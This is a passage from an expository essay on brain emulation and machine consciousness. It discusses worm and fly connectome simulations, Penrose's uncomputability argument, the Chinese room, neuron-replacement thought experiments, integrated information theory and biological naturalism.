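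Penrose's formula does not make collapse uncomputable. A program can calculate the energy E and the collapse time ħ/E to any accuracy. If the outcome is random, as it is in ordinary quantum mechanics and in Diósi's equations, a program with a source of random numbers can simulate it. Penrose therefore has to add that the outcomes in a brain look random but follow a rule that no program can carry out.

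Such a rule might work like the lamp that flashes according to which programs stop. Suppose the nth collapse in a neuron goes one way if program n eventually stops and the other way if it doesn't. A simulation that chose each outcome at random could get the proportions right but would miss the pattern. If the person used the pattern to do mathematics, the simulated person would be worse at it.

Experimenters could not establish that outcomes follow an uncomputable rule just by recording them, because for any finite record there is a program that prints it. They would need a precise theory that predicted the outcomes, and evidence that the theory's rule was uncomputable. Penrose has not written down a rule, so the case for an uncomputable one depends on the argument from Gödel's theorem, which fails.

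Even if Penrose is right, engineers might build a device that exploits the same process, as Chalmers argues. They could, for example, grow microtubules on a chip and have the chip's other circuits read the outcome of each collapse. This artificial system would have whatever advantage the collapses give a human mathematician. Artificial intelligence and superintelligence would therefore remain possible, but step 4 would still fail because it is about ordinary computers.

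Anyone can copy a program from one ordinary computer to another, but quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses this to object to Orch OR, arguing that an agent has to copy its model of the world to deliberate. A brain could avoid the problem by storing its model in ordinary connections between neurons and using quantum states only for consciousness. Engineers could then copy the stored model to a second chip, but not a quantum computation that was still running.

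## The worm and the fly, whose nervous systems have been mapped

If a computer can in principle simulate a brain, animals with few neurons are the obvious place to try. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. A fruit fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons, and researchers published a complete map of their connections in 2024. Such a map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (junctions where one neuron passes signals to another). Researchers have built working models from both maps, but nobody has yet emulated either animal.

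### What the worm's map left out

The biologist John White and his colleagues in Cambridge took about 15 years to map the worm's nervous system. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices under an electron microscope, and traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens, because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and 2,000 connections to muscles (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). The map combined slices from five worms, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out that it left a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly. Biologists have since mapped about ten more worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

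A wiring map does not show how strongly a synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how each neuron responds to its input. Hodgkin and Huxley could measure that response in a squid's nerve fibre half a millimetre wide, but a whole worm is only a tenth as thick. Most of the worm's neurons do not seem to fire impulses. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so the squid measurements are of little use.

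OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the whole animal anyway. It combines a network of simulated neurons with a simulated body in fluid. Experimenters have measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimates many of the others from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm cannot respond to anything it touches or smells. Unlike real worms, it does not search for food or learn.

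BAAIWorm, a model that Chinese researchers published in 2024, adds the missing feedback. The simulated worm senses the concentration of food, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next. It zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and 14 types of ion channel. It divides each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long.

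The researchers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings. They had no such measurements for the connections, so they adjusted the strengths until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons rose and fell together about as much as in real worms. The simulated correlations typically differed from the real ones by about 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. The match is weak evidence that the connections are right, because the researchers tuned the model to produce it. Removing the synapses or the gap junctions impaired the crawling, so the network does contribute to it.

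### Stimulating the worm's neurons one by one

A stricter test is to stimulate one neuron and see whether the wiring predicts which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, aimed the light at one neuron for up to half a second, and watched the rest of the head for 30 seconds before moving to another neuron.

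Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. They then simulated the experiment on a computer, taking the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes the neurons use.

Neurons that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did respond more on average. But its predictions of the size of each response were less accurate than using the same average for every pair of neurons. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response, and some pairs with almost no wiring between them showed a large one.

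Wrong strengths and signs could explain some of this. The worm's AFD neuron can inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases another. Randi and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections to the map. The agreement improved but was still poor.

The map also omits signals that do not pass through synapses. Neurons release small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any neuron with the right receptor. To see how much these signals matter, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of ordinary worms, though still not well.

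The effect is clear in the neuron RID, which has few outgoing connections. The simulation predicted that stimulating RID would not affect three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, some in less than a second. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps which neurons could signal to one another through neuropeptides, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes them.

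Some of the disagreement may come from the experiment or the simulation. The altered worms crawl at about a seventh of the normal speed when free, and the simulation relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. Still, when Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the measured responses instead of the wiring, it was the best of their models at predicting how neurons behave together without stimulation, so the worm's activity is at least partly predictable from the right measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* applies the same one-by-one stimulation to a simulated network of neurons that control crawling, which is a stricter test of a model than whether it crawls.

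### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly's map was possible because software did most of the tracing. People still spent about 33 years of working time correcting its errors. Tracing by hand took 11.2 hours per neuron in 2018, and at that rate the whole brain would have taken nearly 800 years of working time.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. They used the same two equations for every neuron:

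dv/dt = (g − (v + 52))/20

dg/dt = −g/5

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, t is the time in milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons. Without input, v settles at −52. When another neuron fires, g jumps up by 0.275 for each excitatory synapse between them, or down by 0.275 for each inhibitory one. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and v returns to −52.

Suppose a neuron at rest receives one impulse through 100 excitatory synapses. Then g jumps to 27.5, and v rises by at most 4.3 millivolts, peaking about nine milliseconds later. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so it doesn't fire. If a second impulse follows five milliseconds after the first, the two together raise v past −45 and the neuron fires. A single impulse would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make the neuron fire.

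These equations are much simpler than Hodgkin and Huxley's because they leave out ion channels and the shape of the impulse. Shiu and colleagues took the wiring from the map, the signs from software that identifies each neuron's chemical transmitter, and most other numbers from earlier work. They adjusted only one number, 0.275, choosing it so that a realistic signal from the fly's sugar sensors would strongly activate MN9, a neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube).

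They then asked which other neurons would extend the proboscis. In the simulation they stimulated 106 types of neuron one at a time, and in living flies they activated the same types with light:

| Prediction | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Will extend | 10 | 1 |
| Will not extend | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "will not extend" every time would have been right for 92. More impressively, 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct, although only 14 of the 106 types extend the proboscis. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

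Some predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. In a circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and this was also correct.

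These results depended on the wiring. Stimulating the sugar sensors activated MN9 in every simulation with the true connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths at random.

The model missed the effect of an inhibitory neuron type called Phantom, probably because every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so a neuron that works by quieting its neighbours has nothing to quiet. The model also missed the importance of a type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea neurons use neuropeptides, and when they reduced the expression of a gene needed to make neuropeptides in those cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

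### A visual system trained on a film

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues dealt with the missing numbers differently in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. This region repeats the same small circuit for each point in the visual field, so they copied one mapped circuit across 721 points. The resulting model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

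They still had to find 734 numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong each type of synapse is. They showed the network clips from an animated film and adjusted the numbers until a second program could read the direction and speed of movement from the network's activity. They did not fit the numbers to recordings of neurons. They reasoned that if a network had the fly's wiring and could detect motion, it might have to do so the way the fly does.

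They trained 50 versions and examined the ten that detected movement best. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond more to light appearing and others to light disappearing. Experimenters had established which of the two 32 types of neuron respond to more, and the median prediction of the ten versions was correct for all 32 types. The versions also identified T4 and T5, the neurons best known for responding to movement in particular directions. The predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

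Untrained networks with the fly's wiring but random values for the other numbers also accurately predicted neurons' preferences for light or dark, so the wiring accounts for much of the perfect score. They were poor at predicting which neurons detect direction, which required training as well as the wiring. Trained networks given only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring, also did badly.

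This method works only when researchers can say what a circuit is for. Detecting movement is a well-defined task, but nobody could describe the job of most parts of a human brain precisely enough to train a model on it.

### The fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of the brain to a simulated body. According to Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation research, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly, and the claim drew millions of views.

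Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. The team, including Philip Shiu, joined his 2024 brain model to an existing simulated fly body with 87 joints. The program updates the brain, moves the body for 15 milliseconds, passes the new sensory input back to the brain, and repeats. Virtual sugar on a leg activates the model's taste neurons, and virtual dust on the antennae activates its touch neurons.

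In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon reads only a few. Two set the direction, one sets the forward speed, and others trigger cleaning and eating. Separate programs, already trained to imitate walking flies, then move the legs. The team chose by hand how much a given firing rate should change the fly's movements. It also fed in activity from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but calls this "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

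*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* collects neuroscientists' objections to Eon's virtual fly. Eon at first published no data or description of its methods. The virtual fly had no model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands from the brain into leg movements. Critics also asked whether the simulated brain showed known patterns of activity, such as the one tracking which way a real fly is facing. Eon later described its methods and conceded that the results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

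Researchers at the University of Washington illustrated the objection in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a network based on the worm's wiring to the body of a fly. They trained additional networks between the two by trial and error, and the fly walked. This obviously does not show that a worm's brain works like a fly's, so realistic walking is poor evidence that any simulated brain is accurate.

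Reviewers of the paper agreed with that message but wanted more tests. A worm's circuits produce rhythms for crawling, and those rhythms might have helped the fly walk. To find out, the researchers would have to replace the worm's wiring with random wiring, which they had not done. The comparison with Eon is also imperfect, because Eon used existing programs for walking instead of training new networks to make its brain model produce a walk. It used the brain model to control when the fly turned, cleaned itself or ate. The most useful check, which Eon does not report trying, would be to shuffle the fly's wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did for MN9, and see whether the virtual fly still reaches its food.

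### How much detail a brain needs

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate what an emulation requires with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the holiday or say it could not remember.

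How much of the brain an emulation must copy is an open question. In a 2008 report on whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University distinguished eleven levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to quantum states. They also estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain at its normal speed. Four of the levels are:

| Level | What the program keeps track of | Operations a second |
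|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels and voltages in many parts of each neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals in each part as well | 10²⁵ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

Shiu and colleagues' fly model is a simple case of level 4, and BAAIWorm is close to level 5. Most experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. The worm's use of neuropeptides suggests that simulating it requires at least some of level 6. The fastest supercomputers already perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, but simulating a human brain at level 5 would take thousands of them.

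An emulated person would also have to learn. In a real brain, experience strengthens some synapses, weakens others and creates new ones, whereas the connections in Shiu and colleagues' model never change. Fixed connections are acceptable for predicting whether a fly sticks out its proboscis, but a person emulated this way could not form a lasting memory of a conversation.

### Mice and people

The quantities grow enormously from the fly to the human. These figures come mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues:

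| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 139,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Largest share mapped in one piece | All of it | 0.2% | About a millionth |
| Images of the whole brain | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | At least 2 billion terabytes |
| Cost of mapping at $100 a neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

The last row uses the cost per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish, which is down from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm. Mammals' neurons are harder to trace, so the true cost today would be higher. The largest piece of human brain mapped so far is about a cubic millimetre. Software found some 16,000 cells in it, but people had fully checked only 104 when the map came out. Better software may change this quickly. A system called PATHFINDER reportedly lets people check 84 times as much in the same time, and compression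 can shrink the images up to 128-fold.

Computing power is less of an obstacle for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single modern graphics processor can supply. It would also need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a processor holds. With the same computation and memory per neuron, a human brain would need about 10¹⁷ operations a second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes.

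Researchers have already run simulations of that size. A Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons of the human cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, though the computer took nearly ten minutes to simulate each second of activity. Another group simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a whole brain has. These simulations show that computers can handle that many neurons, but neither is a copy of anyone's brain, because neither team had a map of real synapses. The Japanese team, for example, connected its neurons at random according to average distances and densities.

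The activity of living neurons is the hardest thing to measure. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual impulses. The record in mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, at two images a second. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Technicians can image a dead brain at any depth by slicing it, and can take as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think that emulating a mouse will require working out what its neurons do from their structure and chemistry, after learning how to do so in smaller animals.

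### Missing data or a failed argument

Decades of work have not produced an emulation of the worm's 302 neurons, but this is very weak evidence against step 4, the claim that a computer can in principle reproduce what a brain does. The failure could mean that nervous systems do something computers cannot. However, it was likely even if step 4 is true, because a modeller who had the right laws but did not know the strengths of the connections would also have failed. Measurements on yeast were similarly unable to show whether a special law acts in brains.

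If the models fail because data are missing, their predictions should improve when researchers add a known missing factor to the model or remove it from the animal. In the worm, predictions improved when Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs of the connections, and again when they used mutants with fewer neuropeptide signals. In the fly's visual system, models with detailed wiring predicted better than models with only a list of which cell types connect. Another group trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and found that, for one kind of network, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.6. They estimated that predicting two minutes of activity instead of about 15 seconds would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. These results fit the missing-data explanation, but the remaining errors in the worm are large enough to hide other problems.

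In a decisive experiment, researchers would measure a worm's wiring, the strengths and signs of its connections, its neuropeptides and the response of each neuron. They would build a model from those measurements and use it to predict something new, such as what happens when they stimulate three neurons at once. They would repeat the experiment on the real worm, because its responses vary. Suppose those responses differ by 10 per cent between repeats. If the model's error fell from 40 to 25 and then to 12 per cent as researchers added measurements, the problem would have been a lack of data. If the error stayed at 40 per cent after they had included every known factor, something else would be wrong.

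The most likely cause would still be some chemical that nobody had thought to measure. To rule that out, the researchers could remove a single neuron whose behaviour the model got wrong and give it the same voltages and chemicals that it receives inside the worm. If it behaved differently outside the worm with everything else equal, that would be evidence for strong emergence. If it behaved the same but no program could reproduce even its typical responses, an uncomputable process would become a serious possibility. Nobody has reported either result.

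Some of the necessary data may arrive soon. In 2023 researchers proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. For the fly, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes stimulating neurons to measure how strongly they affect one another. A fly's brain has about 19 billion ordered pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01 per cent of them share a synapse, which would leave some two million to measure. Measuring just those pairs would be enough only if neurons that share no synapse have little direct effect on each other. In the worm, neuropeptides carry signals between such neurons, so researchers would need to check how often this happens in flies.

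A young zebrafish may provide the best test. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and they are now mapping the same fish's wiring. Modellers will then be able to use the fish's wiring to predict its activity and compare the predictions with the recording. The recording captures only about one image a second, too slow to show individual impulses, so even a good match would leave the brain's fastest processes untested.

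## Whether a simulated brain would be conscious

Nobody can yet emulate even a worm, but a perfect emulation of a Chinese woman's brain would answer questions about a story as she would. According to step 5, it would also have a mind, so it would understand the story and might feel bored by it. The emulation would claim to understand and feel whether or not it did, so most of the arguments on both sides started as thought experiments.

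### The Chinese room and the simulated storm

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and the rulebook tells him which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. The story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant. If someone asks in Chinese whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle passes out the symbols for "no". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing what a computer does, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

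The usual answer is that Searle is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so he thinks the system wouldn't either. That doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a house can have transparent windows without being transparent itself. If the memorised rules amounted to a second mind, it might understand Chinese even though Searle did not. His stronger objection is that his critics have given no reason to believe in this second mind, other than that the answers are good.

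Some of those critics suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is the emulation in step 4. Searle imagined a man running this program by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse and the answers come out at the end. He thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, they copy the pattern of the firing but lack the brain's "causal properties", meaning whatever in the brain's biology produces understanding.

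At Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second, a man who turned one valve in the plumbing each second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to produce one second of the woman's thinking. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what such a slow system could understand.

Searle, who did not believe in souls, thought that the brain is a machine and that engineers might build another thinking machine, perhaps with a different chemistry. He objected to the idea that a program could be enough for thought, whatever it runs on. He pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench people or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

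Functionalists answer that something is a mental state because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries cause and that makes people cry out and want it to stop. Computational functionalists add that running the right computation is enough to have a mind. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really works out that 7 × 8 is 56. Calculation depends only on how the parts affect one another, while wetness also depends on what they are made of.

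The storm example therefore shows only that some properties are lost in a simulation. Some mental abilities seem more like calculation than wetness. An emulation connected to a robot arm would really pick up a cup, and one that played chess would really find good moves. It is much less clear that the taste of coffee is like calculation. Functionalists also have to explain why the brain does so much computing that nobody feels. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) calls it unclear why only some levels of the brain's computation are conscious.

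### Whether a computation needs an observer

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle went further and argued that computation is not a physical feature of anything. Engineers may decide that 4 volts stands for 0 and 7 volts for 1, but they could assign 0s and 1s to almost anything. He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's steps.

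Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that physical processes are continuous and count as computation only once someone divides them into a finite set of meaningful states. Whoever does this, whom he calls a mapmaker, must already have experiences, so he concludes that computation cannot produce experience. He thinks an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not its program. In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Bishop traces the argument back to Searle and others, and adds that consciousness depends on the physical processes of metabolism.

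The wall is a poor example because nothing anyone does to it has effects like those of typing in WordStar. When a typist presses Q, a Q appears, and if she had pressed W instead, a W would have appeared. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation, based on causes, would probably exclude the wall, but he thought the computation would still depend on an outside interpretation. Bishop says the same about more recent definitions.

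They are right about what symbols mean. Users decide whether the voltages in a chip stand for chess positions or bank balances, but not which voltages cause which others. A charged memory cell can switch on a transistor whether or not anyone interprets it. Functionalists can therefore accept that meanings depend on an observer and base consciousness on causes instead. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes this approach. On this view, a simulation is conscious if it has the right causal organisation itself. It is then a factual question whether a computer simulating a brain has the brain's causal organisation or only contains a description of it.

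### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues that the right organisation is enough. Suppose that a surgeon gradually replaces a man's neurons with chips while he looks at a red apple:

1. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron it replaces would have done.
2. The rest of the brain therefore carries on as before, and so does the man's behaviour.
3. The surgeon continues until no neurons are left.
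4. During the operation the man's consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.
5. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between full experience and none. The surgeon could replace that neuron in smaller pieces, and then either the experience would fade over several pieces or one tiny piece would make all the difference.
6. If it faded, there would be a stage at which the apple looked almost grey to the man, but he still sincerely called it bright red and noticed nothing wrong.
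7. Both of these are hard to believe, so his consciousness probably stays.

Critics have disputed several of these steps. Penrose would reject the first, because he thinks neurons do something uncomputable. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts it, arguing that neurons do more than pass on signals. Some may fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement might need a metabolism too. But the chip only has to affect its neighbours as the neuron did. It might have to release real neuropeptides, like those that carry signals in the worm, but it could release them from a reservoir instead of making them. If a perfect simulation is possible, a chip could also calculate when to release them.

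The sixth step is more doubtful, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual parts of the brain insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that such patients also have trouble reasoning, while the man with the chips reasons perfectly well. That difference is real, but anyone who assumes that a man who reasons normally could not be so wrong about what he sees is already assuming something close to functionalism.

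In 1992, Searle imagined the operation from the patient's point of view. He feels himself going blind and tries to shout for help, but hears his own voice say that he can see a red object. This story does not fit Searle's own view that neurons produce thoughts. The patient's remaining neurons are firing exactly as they would if he were calm, so they should not be producing panic.

Even if the argument works, it applies to billions of chips connected like neurons, while most simulations would run on an ordinary computer. Chalmers addressed this in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) by adding a second series of replacements. First, a tiny demon replaces each chip. Then one demon takes over a neighbour's work, and so on, until a single demon does all the work, updating a slip of paper for each neuron. Chalmers thinks this system, a small version of the Chinese room, would be conscious. But merging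 the demons changes which parts act directly on which others, so someone could accept the first series and reject the second.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a reason to reject the second series. It starts from features that every experience seems to have. One of them is unity: a person looking at a face sees a whole face, not a left half and a separate right half. Tononi infers that the physical basis of an experience must also be a whole, whose parts affect one another so much that nobody could divide it without losing something. The theory measures this with a quantity called φₛ. In outline, the calculation is:

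- Put the system into every possible state and record what it does next. Four units that can each be on or off have 16 states.
- Work out how precisely the system's present state fixes its own previous and next states.
- Divide the system in two, replace the signals that cross the division with random noise, and measure how much precision is lost.
- Repeat this for every possible division. φₛ is the loss from the division that does the least damage.
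- Do the same for other sets of units. A set with a higher φₛ than any set that overlaps it counts as a conscious whole.

Suppose two lamps each take on the other's previous state. If noise replaces the signal to the second lamp, its next state goes from certain to a 50 per cent chance of being on, a loss of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Noise in the other direction also causes a loss of 1 bit, so the two lamps form a whole. If the second lamp copies the first but sends nothing back, noise in the return direction causes no loss, and φₛ is zero.

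Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied this to a small system and a computer that simulates it. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, summarise the results:

| | Original system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
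| Updates for each step of the original | 1 | 8 |
| φₛ of the whole | Above zero | 0 |
| Separate wholes, according to IIT | 1 | 24 small ones |

The computer's program stores a table of the original's behaviour. Every eight updates, the computer looks up the next state and moves to it, so the two systems go through the same states for ever. But the computer does not form a whole, and *Only what exists can cause* (2022) calls it "dust". One reason is that its clock sends signals to the other parts but runs regardless of what they do, like the lamp. When the team changed the original system, its causal structure changed a great deal, but the computer's stayed much the same. A larger computer of this kind could simulate a brain, and Marshall and colleagues think that it too would be a collection of fragments.

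An obvious objection is that the calculation uses too fine a scale. If eight updates were counted as one and groups of components as single units, the computer might match the original. IIT allows larger units, but only if each is itself integrated. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to do the calculation for larger units, and according to the 2025 summary, the computer still fails to match the original. The result therefore depends partly on IIT's rule about what counts as a unit, and a functionalist has no particular reason to accept that rule.

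In their 2015 paper *Consciousness*, Tononi and Christof Koch compare a simulated brain with a simulated star. A computer simulating a star does not bend space and time as the star's mass would, and they think that consciousness, like mass, is a real causal power that a simulation lacks. They don't rule out conscious machines, since chips built with the same kind of connections as a brain might form a whole. Marshall and colleagues propose to do the calculation for such chips.

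Some facts about the brain fit Tononi's theory, IIT. The cerebellum has about four fifths of the brain's neurons, but people can lose it and remain conscious. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum's circuits run side by side with little contact. The complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is also a good guide to whether a patient is conscious, as IIT led researchers to expect. But this test does not measure φₛ, and other theories can also explain why it works. In a large experiment published in 2025, researchers did not find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that IIT's supporters had predicted. In 2014 Aaronson pointed out that, according to IIT, a big enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person. Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious.

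Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the "unfolding" objection to IIT in 2019. According to IIT, a system needs loops to be conscious. But if a network with loops has to run only for a limited time, engineers can always replace it with one that has no loops and gives the same outputs. To copy ten steps of a four-unit network, they could build ten layers of four units, each doing what the original did in one step and passing the result forward. If each network controlled a hand that pressed a button for "I see red", both hands would press at the same moments. Yet IIT implies that the layered network is not conscious, so Doerig and colleagues concluded that the theory is either false or untestable.

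*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* accepts that an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does. The theory's supporters say they test it on people, who can be assumed to be conscious, and then extend it to machines. This is reasonable, but a functionalist theory could fit the same evidence from people and differ only in its predictions about machines. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) argues that functionalist theories avoid a related objection, because they make the same prediction about any two machines that compute the same thing. This keeps their predictions from conflicting with the machines' reports, but it doesn't show that the reports are true.

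Murray Shanahan uses neuron replacement to argue against IIT in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). If Tononi is right, and a surgeon replaced a person's neurons with digital simulations, the person would at some point lose all experience but still talk about having it. Tononi's supporters accept this. A sudden loss is also less of a problem for them than for most, because a small change in the wiring can alter which set of units has the highest φₛ.

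### Biological naturalism

Seth suspects that consciousness requires life, a view he calls biological naturalism and defends in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* summarises it as the claim that consciousness needs a living, organic substrate.

Seth first argues that brains, unlike computers, have no division between program and hardware. A programmer can move a program from one computer to another because the program is separate from the hardware. But when a neuron fires, its channels, chemistry and connections all change a little, and the cell uses energy to keep itself alive. Seth also thinks that brains evolved first of all to regulate the body, by predicting and controlling heart rate, blood sugar and so on, and that emotions are how this regulation feels. Nothing would die if the blood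 sugar in a simulated body fell to zero.

The 2026 paper *Can artificial systems become conscious?* grants that simulated metabolism is physically different from real metabolism, but denies that this alone shows that consciousness requires biology. Chalmers likewise says that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but that the same is true of neurons. Defenders of biological naturalism can point out that everything known to be conscious is alive. But these same beings also have neurons, contain carbon and are descended from fish, so we can't tell from them which of these features matters.

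In intensive care, machines can breathe for a patient, pump blood and keep blood pressure steady, and the patient may still be awake. This counts against the idea that a brain must control its own body to be conscious. It leaves open whether the brain's cells must be alive, because no one has ever kept a person awake without living cells.

### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience. If a zombie burns its hand, it pulls the hand away, swears, and later describes the pain, but it never felt any. Nobody believes that zombies exist. Chalmers made them famous in 1996 with an argument that consciousness is not physical:

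1. People can conceive of a world physically identical to this one but without experience, and there is no contradiction in the idea.
2. If such a world is conceivable in this way, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts do not by themselves guarantee the facts about experience.
4. So experience is something over and above the physical facts.

Most critics reject the second step, because people can seem to conceive of something impossible, such as water that isn't H₂O. Chalmers answers that they are imagining a different liquid that looks like water. He says the same explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

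Causal closure, the claim that only physical causes move the atoms in a brain, does not help either side. In the zombie world, every atom moves for the same physical reasons as in ours, so closure is true in both. A supporter of the zombie argument could therefore accept a proof of closure. For the same reason, the zombie argument does not count against steps 2, 3 and 4.

The zombie argument is compatible with conscious computers. Chalmers believes a law of nature connects experience with causal organisation, so a good enough emulation would be conscious in this world. The argument is awkward for him, though, because his zombie twin would write the same books about consciousness for the same physical reasons. His own experience therefore seems to have had no effect on what he wrote.

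### Chips that suppress deviations

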